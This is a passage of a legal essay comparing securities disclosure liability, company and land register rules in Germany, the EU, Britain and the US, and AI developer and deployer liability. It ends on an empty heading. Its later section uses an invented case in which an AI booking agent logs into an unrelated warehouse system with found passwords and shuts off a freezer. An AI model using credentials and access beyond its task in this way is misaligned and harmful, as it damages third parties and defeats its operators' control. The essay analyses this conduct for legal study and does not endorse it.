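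Suppose a buyer paid the offering price of $83 each for 100 Anthropic shares and sold them for $60 each after a safety claim in the registration statement turned out to be false. Damages would start at 100 × ($83 − $60) = $2,300. If Anthropic proved that $8 of the fall in the share price came from a general drop in technology shares, the buyer would recover 100 × ($23 − $8) = $1,500. Damages for someone who had paid $100 on the stock exchange would also be measured from $83, and that buyer would have to show that the shares came from this offering.

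Anthropic announced that the registration statement took effect on November 18, so section 11 applies to the text as it stood that day. A sentence that appeared only in the September draft would not count.

Suppose, as an illustration, that by November 18 Anthropic had already found that its alignment tests no longer worked. "May decline" would then present something that had already happened as only a possibility. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered similar wording in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google had found a flaw that exposed private data on its social network, Google+, while Alphabet told investors in its reports that its risks had not materially changed. The court let the main claims over those reports proceed.

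Alphabet later settled with the shareholders for $350 million. Google had settled for $7.5 million with the network's users, whose data the flaw had exposed. The two groups suffered different losses and neither settlement was a court judgment, but the gap suggests that American law strongly favours investors over customers when a technology company keeps quiet about a flaw.

Delaware law has a similar gap. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company must report periodically on how it has served those people. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how it balances these interests. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate statement of the risks to the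 public. That would be useful, but it wouldn't change customers' legal position unless a statute also said who could sue if the statement was false.

### The case for letting deployers sue

A $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter a company that has just taken part in a $93.5 billion share sale. Private claims would make a false report more expensive, and they could go ahead even if a state attorney general lacked the staff or interest to pursue a case. Anthropic made a related argument about SB 1047. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), it thought that tying liability to companies' safety protocols would encourage them to write effective ones.

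Deployers also have a better claim to compensation than many shareholders do. When a company pays damages to people who bought its shares, the money comes partly from its other shareholders, who may be just as innocent. Investors with broad portfolios often both receive such damages and help pay them. By contrast, a payment to a deployer moves the loss from a business that trusted a false report to the business that wrote it.

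The main difficulty is the size of the claims. Section 11 damages cannot exceed the price of the shares, but a popular model may have thousands of deployers, each with its own lost contracts and repair bills, so a developer could not estimate its liability in advance. Capping each deployer's claim at the fees it had paid over the previous year or two would make that liability predictable, but would leave larger losses uncompensated.

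### Does liability make filings worse?

Companies that fear lawsuits may warn about everything and explain very little. Anthropic's registration statement seems to be an example. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the statement's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also sold shares this year. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate.

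Some of the warnings are of little use to customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This is true of every frontier model, and a hospital cannot guard against a capability that nobody has named. The 13% figure, which measures how often the problem arose, came from a system card, which carried much less liability than a securities filing.

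One company's documents cannot settle the matter. Anthropic might have written two such documents even if nobody could sue over either, because investors and engineers want different things. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Liability seems to have made Anthropic's filing longer but not dishonest, since some of its admissions are specific and damaging. Nolan quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

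Specific questions would help to catch omissions like Cruise's and would also reduce the padding. A developer that must state which tests it ran on a model version, and what the scores were, cannot protect itself with pages about uncertainty. If the law made the developer liable only for its answers to such questions, it would gain little from adding general warnings.

### Protecting candid reports

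Incident reports are a harder case than capability reports because a good one describes the company's mistakes. Hoefer points out that such a description can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent a repeat. In guidance from October, the federal government asked developers for this kind of candour, including a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The guidance is voluntary, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to write as little as possible.

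Existing safe harbours are narrow. A 1995 law shields listed companies from private suits over predictions accompanied by meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement. The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents protects a company from liability under Rule 10b-5 solely for missing the four-day reporting deadline, but the company is still liable if the report it eventually files is false.

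Aviation offers a better model for AI incidents. Federal law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but they can still obtain wreckage data and question witnesses. An injured passenger can therefore still sue, but must prove the case without the board's conclusions.

A state could give a developer's root-cause analysis the same protection while leaving activity logs, internal messages and test results available to courts. Hugging Face could still prove what OpenAI's agents did to it, and OpenAI's engineers could explain frankly in writing why the test environment failed without supplying evidence for the other side's case. The protection should not cover a report the developer knew was false, and it should end if the developer learns of a serious error and does not correct it.

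## Unregistered facts in company and land registers

Most securities claims concern something false in a document, but company and land registers raise the problem of a fact that somebody should have registered and didn't. The question is whether such a fact counts against an outsider who knew it anyway. It does under German, EU and British company law. American states differ on this for land. The outsider's knowledge mostly makes no difference under English land law or American law on competing secured loans.

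The party arguing that the other side's knowledge of an unregistered fact should count is usually the one who failed to register it. Courts and legislators therefore have to choose between a party who was careless and one who may have behaved badly.

### Section 15 of the German Commercial Code

Germany's commercial register records facts such as who may sign contracts for a business and who its partners are. Section 15 of the Commercial Code sets out what follows when an entry is missing, correct or wrong.

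Under paragraph 1, a business cannot use a registrable fact against an outsider until the fact has been entered and announced, unless the outsider already knew it. In a teaching case from the University of Potsdam, a merchant revokes an agent's *Prokura*, a broad power to sign for the business, but the revocation is never entered in the register. The agent then orders goods in the merchant's name from a seller who doesn't know about the revocation. The merchant has to pay, but could have refused if the seller had known.

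*HGB*, a commentary on the code (Röhricht, Graf von Westphalen and Haas, 2019), explains that outsiders lose the protection only if they have positive knowledge of the unregistered fact. They keep it if they were merely careless, or if they knew facts that pointed to the truth but not the truth itself. In 2010 a court in Oldenburg considered a firm that knew its trading partner had dismissed its managing director, but also knew that the director was fighting the dismissal in court. The firm could in principle go on treating the director as authorised until the register showed the dismissal or the firm knew it was valid.

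The business has to prove what the outsider knew at the time of the contract. The outsider doesn't have to prove reliance or even have looked at the register. If the registry caused the delay in registering a fact, the business may have a claim against the state, but it still can't use that fact against the outsider. Its best protection is to tell its trading partners directly, though this works only against those it tells.

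Outsiders can also choose to rely on the true position instead of the registered one, and German courts let them combine the two. In a 1975 case, a limited partnership had two fully liable partners who, according to the register, had to sign together. One left, but nobody registered the departure. The other then signed a contract alone, and the customer demanded payment from the partner who had left. The Federal Court of Justice allowed the claim. The departed partner was still liable because the register did not show the departure, and the contract was valid because only one partner actually remained to sign it. Critics compare this to picking the raisins out of a cake, since the contract would have been invalid if both partners had remained. Röhricht and colleagues defend the result, arguing that paragraph 1 protects only the outsider.

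Paragraph 1 covers only registrable facts. If a managing director loses mental capacity and therefore the office, an outsider can rely on the lack of an entry recording the loss of office, but not on the director's capacity to make a contract, because capacity is not a registrable fact. The paragraph also applies only to business dealings, so someone hit by a company's van cannot use it to claim against a partner who left the year before.

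Under paragraph 2, a correct entry counts against everyone once it is announced, including people who never saw it. An outsider is exempt for the first 15 days if they prove that they neither knew the fact nor should have known it. This exception rarely helps, because courts treat a merchant who doesn't follow the announcements as careless.

However, a correct entry is sometimes not enough. Suppose a sole trader converts the business to a form with limited liability and registers the change, but doesn't tell a long-standing supplier. The courts have treated relying on the register against that supplier as an abuse.

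Paragraph 3 is about wrong announcements. An outsider can hold the business to the announced fact unless they knew it was wrong, and carelessness again makes no difference. Most German lawyers add an unwritten condition, that the business must have contributed to the error in some way. A correct application that officials garbled is enough. A wealthy stranger whom a forger registers as a partner is not liable. (Paragraph 4 says only that, for a foreign company's German branch, the entry and announcement by the branch's local court are decisive.)

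### The European and British versions

EU law requires a similar scheme in every member state. Under Article 16 of *Directive (EU) 2017/1132*, a company can rely on its registrable documents and details against outsiders only after disclosing them in the register, unless it proves that the outsiders knew of them. Outsiders themselves can rely on undisclosed information, unless the lack of disclosure means it has no effect.

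Section 1079 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006* applies the same idea to just five events: a change to the company's articles, a change of directors, a change of registered office (for the delivery of documents), a winding-up order, and the appointment of a liquidator in a voluntary winding up.

| Time of the transaction | Germany | EU directive | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Company must prove the outsider knew | Company must prove the outsider knew | Company must show the outsider knew |
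| First 15 days after publication | Outsider must prove they neither knew nor should have known | Outsider must prove it was impossible to know | Outsider must show they were unavoidably prevented from knowing |
| Later | Fact counts against everyone | Company can rely on the fact | Company can rely on the fact |

Suppose a company removes a director on March 2, 2026, the register publishes the change on March 16, and the former director keeps signing orders. If a supplier accepts an order on March 10, the company can rely on the removal only by proving that the supplier knew of it. If the supplier accepts one on March 20, the company can rely on the removal unless the supplier has an excuse for not knowing of it. Under these rules, the company can rely on the removal for orders accepted from April 1 even if the supplier has an excuse.

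The excuse in the directive is narrower than the German one. "Impossible" seems to exclude a busy shopkeeper who didn't check the announcements for a week. Röhricht and colleagues would be lenient about everyday purchases and impose the duty to check only on large deals and dealings with new trading partners. They doubt that the directive's wording rules this out, but according to another commentary it does.

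Publication also does less in Britain than in Germany. The Court of Appeal held in the 1980s, under an earlier version of section 1079, that publication removes a bar to the company's relying on an event but does not mean that everyone else is treated as knowing about it. A landlord had accepted rent from a company after notice of its winding up appeared in the official gazette, and the court did not treat the landlord as having known of the winding up.

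### One house, two buyers

American land registers mostly hold copies of deeds, which buyers "record" at a county office. One purpose of the system, according to the title insurer Stewart's *Underwriting Manual* (2005), is to protect later buyers against secret transfers. Every state has a statute for the case in which an owner sells the same property twice, and there are three main types:

- Under a race statute, the first buyer to record wins, whatever that buyer knew. North Carolina has this rule.
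- Under a notice statute, a later buyer who pays and has no notice of the earlier sale wins, even without recording first. Florida is an example, as Barnes Walker's *Recording Statute* explains.
- Under a race-notice statute, the later buyer must have had no notice and must also record first. The Underwood Law Firm puts California in this group.

Suppose A sells a house to B on June 1, and B does not record the deed. On June 10, A sells the same house to C, who pays the full price.

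| | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C knows of B and records first | C wins | B wins | B wins |
| C does not know of B and records first | C wins | C wins | C wins |
| C does not know of B, but B records first | B wins | C wins | B wins |

In the last row, B records after C's purchase but before C records, perhaps on June 12. If B had recorded by June 9, C would have had constructive notice and would lose under all three rules.

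Only the first row tests how the law treats a buyer who knew of the earlier sale. Under the race statute, C can take a house that C knew belonged to somebody else, and B's only remedy is normally to sue A, who may have left with both payments. In the last row, both buyers are innocent. C wins under a notice statute because C could not have discovered B's deed on June 10. B wins under a race-notice statute, so that a later searcher can rank the two deeds by their recording dates if neither buyer had notice. Even in a notice state, C should record quickly, because A could sell the house a third time.

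Stewart also lists a fourth type, which gives the first buyer a grace period. If the period were 30 days and B recorded on June 25, B would win even if C had recorded on June 10 without knowing of B's purchase. A cautious buyer in such a state would have to wait 30 days before paying, to be sure that no earlier buyer could still record in time.

"Notice" in these statutes usually includes constructive notice, so C would normally lose to B if B's family had already moved in and C never asked why. German company law, by contrast, does not hold careless ignorance against a third party before publication. The American rule protects B better, but it means a buyer has to inspect the house as well as the register.

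### Lenders who know about each other

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted, governs loans secured on movable property such as machinery. A lender protects its claim by filing a short public notice with a state office. Between two lenders who have both filed, section 9-322 generally gives priority to the first to file, regardless of what either knew.

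Suppose a bank lends a printing firm $80,000 against its presses and forgets to file. A finance company that knows about the bank's loan lends the firm another $70,000 against the same presses and files immediately. The bank files a month later. The firm then fails and the presses sell for $100,000. The finance company recovers its full $70,000 and the bank gets the remaining $30,000. If the finance company's knowledge had counted against it, the bank would have got $80,000 and the finance company $20,000.

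This is less harsh than it looks, because the code lets a lender file before it lends. The bank could have searched the register, filed, and then handed over the money with its priority secure. Lenders do this routinely and the fee is small, so a bank that forgets has little excuse.

Knowledge still matters elsewhere in Article 9. A firm that buys used machinery outside the seller's ordinary trade takes it free of a lender's unfiled claim only if the firm did not know of the claim. The original code had a similar condition for creditors who seized property through the courts, but the drafters removed it in 1972. They seem to have been more willing to ignore a professional creditor's knowledge than a buyer's.

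### A farm for £500

England adopted the strictest version for some rights over land, and *Midland Bank v Green* (1981) was an extreme test of it. In 1961 Walter Green gave his son Geoffrey an option to buy the family's farm. Geoffrey could have registered the option under the Land Charges Act 1925, but nobody did. After a family quarrel in 1967, Walter sold the farm, worth around £40,000, to his wife for £500 to defeat the option.

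The act made an unregistered option void against anyone who bought the land "for money or money's worth". The trial judge ruled for the wife, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Denning held that £500 was not money's worth for such a farm, and that the act did not protect a deliberate attempt to defeat someone's right.

The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. The act required a payment but not an adequate one, and it did not mention good faith. Lord Wilberforce thought Parliament might have left out good faith on purpose, to spare courts from examining people's motives. He asked whether family feeling should "be denied a protection afforded to simple greed". The wife had left the farm in her will to all five of her children, including Geoffrey, so she may have wanted to share it out fairly and gain nothing herself.

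Geoffrey would probably have won in most American states, because his mother knew about the option. Under a race statute she could have defeated him, but only by recording first.

The ruling settled who owned the farm, but not who had to pay for the loss. In *Midland Bank Trust Co Ltd v Green (No 3)*, the Court of Appeal held in 1982 that the parents could be liable for conspiring to break the contract with their son. Another judge had already held the solicitors liable for negligence because they had failed to register the option. English law thus let a buyer who knew about the unregistered option keep the land, while allowing claims for money against the people who had caused the loss.

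### How English judges have softened the rule

Some judges have been uncomfortable with this. In Estates Gazette's *Peffer v Rigg and another*, a man held a house in trust for himself and a relative by marriage. When he and his wife divorced, he transferred it to her for £1, and she knew about the trust. The judge held in 1976 that a buyer who has notice of something affecting the title cannot be in good faith, so the wife had to respect the trust. That case fell under a different statute, which covered registered titles and did mention good faith.

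According to the case summary *Peffer v Rigg and Another*, the Court of Appeal strongly criticised this reasoning in *Chaudhary v Yavuz* (2011). That case concerned a neighbour's unregistered right to use a staircase on the buyer's land. The buyer did not have to respect the right, even though anyone visiting the property could see the staircase.

A company called Wallcite bought property that was subject to an unregistered option. One of its directors had once written to ask whether the option's holder wanted to use it, so the Court of Appeal admitted that ignoring the option might seem "surprising and unfair", according to Estates Gazette. The court enforced the option, but it did so because the holder occupied part of the property, a ground that Parliament narrowed in 2002.

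Courts have also found ways to hold the seller to its agreement. In *Coles & Ors v Samuel Smith Old Brewery (Tadcaster) & Anor* (2007), a brewery company had granted an option over land, then sold the land cheaply to its own subsidiary. The judgment followed the Green decision, so the option did not bind the subsidiary. But the option holders still won their appeal, having argued that a court could order the parent company to make its subsidiary hand over the land. A seller who still controls the buyer therefore benefits much less from a rule that ignores the buyer's knowledge.

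### Should knowledge count?

The argument from fairness is that a register exists to inform people, so someone who already knows a fact loses nothing if its entry is missing. C can walk away from the house or offer less for it, while B may lose a home. If knowledge doesn't count, people can also use the register to take property from those who haven't registered, as Walter Green did. A land law textbook from Oxford University Press calls the old English doctrine of notice "fundamentally ethical" and says that more mechanical rules have largely replaced it.

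The main objection is that C's knowledge is hard to prove, whereas a recording date takes minutes to check. B and C have opposing interests in whether C knew, and the evidence may be a conversation at a party. The House of Lords ruled on the Green farm more than a decade after the 1967 sale, and the passage of time makes it no easier to establish what someone knew.

Knowledge is also hard to define. In *Smith v Morrison and another*, reported in Estates Gazette, the second buyer of a farm knew that an earlier buyer claimed to have a binding contract, but honestly doubted that the claim was valid. The judge treated honest doubt as good faith, and the second buyer won. The opposite result would have let anyone hold up a sale by sending the buyer a letter making a weak claim.

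This objection applies much more to broad versions of the rule than to narrow ones. A court that asks what a sensible buyer would have discovered must reconstruct the whole transaction. Under German law, the only question is whether the outsider actually knew, and the party who failed to register must prove it. In practice that party will usually need a letter, an email or an admission. Lord Wilberforce's concern was mostly about motives, and a court can find that a buyer knew of an option without asking why she bought the farm. The narrow rule does let some dishonest people escape because they were careful about what they put in writing.

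Another argument for ignoring knowledge of unregistered facts is that it encourages people to register, but the effect is probably small. Suppose recording a deed costs $50 and protects a house worth $300,000. If knowledge never counts, recording is worthwhile when the chance of a rival buyer is above 50 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 6,000. If knowledge does count, and half of all rival buyers would know about the first sale, the figure becomes 1 in 3,000. A sensible buyer would record in both cases. The people who don't are mostly those who forgot, never knew they had to, or left it to a solicitor, and a harsher rule will not change what many of them do.

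The law has good reason to treat professionals and amateurs differently. Banks know about the filing system and can spread an occasional loss over thousands of loans, so ignoring whether one bank knew of another's unfiled interest avoids a lot of litigation and does little harm. A son with an option from his father is in a much worse position, because he may not know about the filing system and cannot spread the loss.

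The English combination, in which the buyer keeps the land and the wronged party sues for money, still leaves the family with the trial that the register was supposed to make unnecessary, because the claim for conspiracy needs evidence of what the parents knew and intended. The next buyer benefits, since they can rely on the register without asking what the Greens knew. That protection matters much more for land, which people resell and mortgage for centuries, than for a single contract between a company and its supplier, where there may be no next buyer.

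## A deployer who knows of a hazard that was never filed

No court appears to have decided whether an unfiled warning about an AI model counts against a deployer who read it, so this section uses a hypothetical case.

In the invented case, a freight company uses a developer's model as an agent that books delivery slots at warehouses. On March 1, 2027, the developer emails its business customers a warning that the agent sometimes uses passwords it finds in old files to log in to systems outside its task. It did so in 12 of 4,000 test runs. The developer promises a fix by March 15 and advises customers, until then, to have a person approve each login or to stop using the agent. It does not file the warning with any authority.

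The freight company's operations manager reads the email and changes nothing. On March 9 the agent finds no free slot at the cold store of a seafood wholesaler, which has no contract with either company. The agent logs in to the wholesaler's warehouse system with an old password and marks a freezer hall as empty to free up space. The system switches off the cooling, and $5 million of fish thaws.

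California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report of this loss, because it injured nobody, is far below $1 billion and involved no deception of the developer. The case therefore also includes an invented statute that requires developers to file known hazards in a public registry. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as in California's SB 53.

### What the AI statutes leave open

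The three state acts and the EU's AI Act do not treat anyone as knowing what a developer has published or filed, and they do not exclude a warning that the developer failed to file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like the California and New York acts, leaves duties and remedies under other law intact.

The wholesaler's claim therefore depends on ordinary liability law, which in the United States mostly means negligence. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for harm from foundation models, partly because it is general enough to fit situations legislators did not foresee.

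### Was the freight company careless?

According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the US Congress, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The injury is clear here because the fish were the wholesaler's property. American courts often reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, so the wholesaler might have recovered nothing if the agent had only cancelled $5 million of orders.

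The freight company can't blame the agent. The law firm Dickinson Wright's overview, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), explains that the American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to treat its website chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer.

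The main dispute would be about precautions. A business is careless if it runs something without reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known of the risk. The wholesaler doesn't need to show that the freight company should have known, because the operations manager read the email. The Justice Speakers Institute considers ignoring a system's limitations a form of ordinary negligence. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may cite a company's internal AI rules as evidence of the care it owed, so if the freight company had a policy of pausing any agent after a security alert, that would help the wholesaler.

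A simple cost-benefit test helps to show which precautions were reasonable. It comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the chance of the loss and L is its size. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way, and juries rarely do the calculation. But the test still shows how the email changes the case.

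The developer's tests suggest that the agent strays in 0.3% of tasks. If the freight company runs 2,000 tasks before the fix arrives, it should expect about six intrusions. If one intrusion in 300 would cause a $5 million loss, the chance of such a loss is about 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, and the expected loss is $100,000. Suspending the agent for two weeks would cost $40,000. Paying a clerk to approve logins would cost $10,000 and, in this example, reduce the chance of a loss to 0.5%.

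| Choice | Cost of precaution | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Clerk approves each login | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Suspend the agent | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The freight company was clearly careless to carry on using the agent without any changes, but it did not have to stop using it. If it had hired the clerk and the agent had still got past them, the company would have had a good defence, even though suspending the agent would have prevented the loss.

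Without the email, the freight company might reasonably have estimated P, the chance of a loss, at 0.1%. The expected loss would then have been $5,000, too little to justify either precaution. The email raised the estimate to 2%. A filing with no information new to the company would not have changed the estimate.

### Four combinations

In the table, "known" means that the operations manager read the email, and "not known" means that the developer sent none.

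| Hazard | What the freight company owes the wholesaler | What it can claim from the developer | Developer's defence based on the email | Developer's penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed and known | A large share of the loss | Anything it pays beyond its own share | Fairly strong, but not complete | None |
| Filed, not known | A share, if a careful company would have checked the registry | Probably most of what it pays, since the developer could have emailed | None, though the developer can point to the filing | None |
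| Not filed, known | A large share of the loss | Anything it pays beyond its own share | Fairly strong, but not complete | Up to $1 million |
| Not filed, not known | Probably nothing, unless it had other warning signs | Nearly all of anything it does pay | None | Up to $1 million |

If the freight company knew of the hazard, whether the hazard was filed affects the penalty and little else. Filing matters to the company's liability mainly when it did not know, because the wholesaler could then argue that the company should have checked the registry.

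It is harder to decide whether a deployer knew of a hazard if the warning was in an email nobody read. Under California's commercial law, a company has notice of a fact once it has received a notification of it, but that law was not written for accidents involving strangers. In a negligence case, the wholesaler would argue that a careful business reads messages sent to the address it gave for security notices. That argument seems right if the developer used that address, but much weaker if it wrote to a salesperson who had left.

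### Dividing the $5 million

Most American states let a jury divide fault by percentage, a system called comparative fault. Suppose the jury assigns 60% to the freight company for ignoring the email, 35% to the developer for selling an agent that breaks into other systems, and 5% to the wholesaler for never cancelling the old password. The wholesaler bears $250,000 of its $5 million loss and can recover the other $4.75 million. The freight company's share is $3 million and the developer's is $1.75 million.

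Who pays also depends on whether liability is several, meaning each defendant pays only its own share, or joint and several, meaning the victim can collect everything from either defendant (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). If the freight company has only $1 million, the wholesaler gets $2.75 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability it gets the full $4.75 million, of which the developer pays $3.75 million. Some states make a defendant liable for the whole amount only if its fault reaches a threshold. If that threshold were 51%, the developer, at 35%, would pay only its own share.

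Colorado has a rule of this kind for AI, though it would not cover a case involving a freezer. Nguyen and colleagues report that the state's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

The split might also be less favourable to the freight company than a lawyer would predict. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants stories about harm from AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. After being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The study's "deployer" was the company offering the AI product, so the freight company more closely resembles its "user". A real jury might therefore blame the freight company, or even the wholesaler, for things the developer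 should have fixed. But the participants judged short written stories online, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with one another.

### What the private warning does for the developer

If the developer had neither filed the hazard nor emailed anyone, a jury might assign 90% of the fault to the developer and 5% each to the freight company and the wholesaler. The developer's share would then be $4.5 million, which is $2.75 million more than with the email.

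The developer would probably rely on two California Supreme Court cases. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about a danger they already know or should know. The user was an air-conditioning technician, and the danger was a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the court held that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn people further down the supply chain by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to protect them.

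The developer's reliance on the freight company was reasonable up to a point. A freight company that runs unattended agents may not be an expert in how models fail, but the developer described the failure and gave simple instructions that took very little expertise to follow. The developer also had no way to warn the wholesaler, because it could not have known that the wholesaler had any connection with the agent.

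The email would be a defence to the claim that the developer failed to warn, but not to a claim that the agent was badly designed. It is also good evidence that the developer knew of the danger by March 1 and kept the agent running for another eight days. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing fault by asking who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise and who departed from the shared task, with the log of the interaction as the main evidence. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and one engineer could have disabled outside logins for every customer in an afternoon, that control counts heavily against the developer.

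A developer might argue that the manager's decision to carry on broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses that defence for users who deliberately disable a model's safeguards. The defence is weaker here, because anyone who emails a warning to thousands of businesses should expect some to ignore it. A court would more likely reduce the developer's share of liability than excuse the developer entirely.

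The missing filing gives the wholesaler another argument. If a defendant breaks a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm it caused, courts often treat the breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. But the wholesaler must still show that the missing filing caused the fish to thaw. The freight company already had the information, so a filing would probably not have changed its behaviour. The wholesaler would need to show that it would have read the registry and cancelled its old passwords, or that officials would have ordered the developer to switch off the feature. Without such evidence, the developer owes the wholesaler nothing extra for not filing, though it still owes the state a penalty.

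### Contracts between the two companies

Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers and deployers are usually corporations, which can divide the risk by contract before an accident or by settlement after one. These contracts can be one-sided. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Those terms do not bind the wholesaler, which never agreed to them and can still sue the developer. But if they require the freight company to reimburse the developer afterwards, the freight company's bill rises from $3 million to $4.75 million, whatever percentages the jury chose.

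Failing to file could weaken the developer's position on this point. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own violation of law, so the freight company could argue that the developer cannot use the contract to escape the consequences of breaking the filing statute. The developer would reply that the violation caused no harm because the freight company had the email, and on these facts that reply would be hard to rebut. A deployer that had received no warning would have a much stronger case.

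A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for better terms in advance: direct notice of known hazards within a set time, a named contact on each side, a copy of every registry filing, and no charge while it suspends an agent on the developer's advice. The waiver of charges could matter a good deal because it lowers the cost of suspending the agent.

### How pending bills would change the result

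The *AI LEAD Act* would create federal claims against both developers and deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer could be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. The freight company modified nothing, but the email told customers to supervise logins, so the wholesaler could argue that running the agent unsupervised was no longer an intended use. A warning can therefore narrow a system's intended use even if it isn't in the original manual.

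Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, adds that the bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the developer's share. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is somewhat more favorable to deployers because it does not count routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering or use within the developer's documented limits as a substantial alteration.

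Current federal hacking law requires intent. Law firms cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* say no court has decided how to find intent when a program, rather than a person, causes the intrusion. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would address this by covering operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also cover developers that knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and lacked reasonable safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains. The email would be evidence against both companies. The developer could face criminal as well as civil liability, so its lawyers might advise it to send vaguer emails.

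Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders such as the wholesaler to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of these bills has become law.

### The same loss in Europe

If the companies were European, national law would decide most of the case. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, as the online guide AI Standard of Care notes. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, a company that carelessly damages someone's property must pay for the damage. The email would be evidence of carelessness under German law too.

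The AI Act gives private communication a more formal role than American law does. Article 53(1)(b) requires a developer to give businesses that build AI systems on its model up-to-date documentation, with enough detail for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the freight company had built its own agent on the model, the developer might have had to include the warning in that documentation. The duty does not extend to a business that merely uses a finished agent, so that business would depend on the agent's supplier to pass the warning on.

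Article 26 sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, most of which will apply from December 2, 2027. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. This duty applies wherever the deployer learned of the danger. A freight-booking agent is not high-risk and thawed fish are only a property loss, so Article 26 would not help the wholesaler. An employer that read a similar email about a hiring agent with access to applicants' data would probably have to stop using it, even if no one had filed the hazard.

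The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives the wholesaler no claim. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for business.

Suppose the agent had instead erased a family's photographs. The family could claim from the company that made the agent and, if the model was defective, from the model's developer as the maker of a component. The directive does not make a business liable for merely using the agent, although a business that substantially modifies a product before putting it into service can count as its manufacturer. The freight company's failure to act on the email would not reduce the developer's liability to the family. The developer could only try to recover some of the money from the freight company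 afterwards, under national law.

### Why a hazard is not like a deed

The results so far depend on treating an unfiled hazard differently from an unrecorded deed. A land register has to rank competing claims to the same house, and a company register protects people who deal with a business. But filing a hazard gives nobody a right, and the agent is equally dangerous with or without an entry. A careful person who learns of a hazard from a warning acts on it, wherever the warning came from.

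If a court applied the register rules anyway, following the English approach in the Green case, it would treat the email as irrelevant because the developer had not filed the hazard. The son lost that case, but he could have registered his option. Here the loser could be the wholesaler, which had nothing to file and did not know the agent existed. The wholesaler could still sue the developer, but if the developer were insolvent, the wholesaler would bear the loss and the company that ignored the warning would pay nothing.

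If the German rule on company registers applied to accidents, it would lead to the opposite result, because the freight company actually knew of the hazard.

The difficulty of proving what someone knew is also a weaker reason for ignoring knowledge here, because a negligence case involves that inquiry anyway. Nobody can judge the freight company's precautions without asking what risk it faced.

The comparison with registers is stronger for claims between the developer and the deployer, because they do business with each other. A deployer might fairly expect to find every known hazard in one official, dated place instead of among hundreds of emails. A rule that stopped the developer from using an unfiled warning against its own customer would not be absurd.

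### Does this reward developers who do not file?

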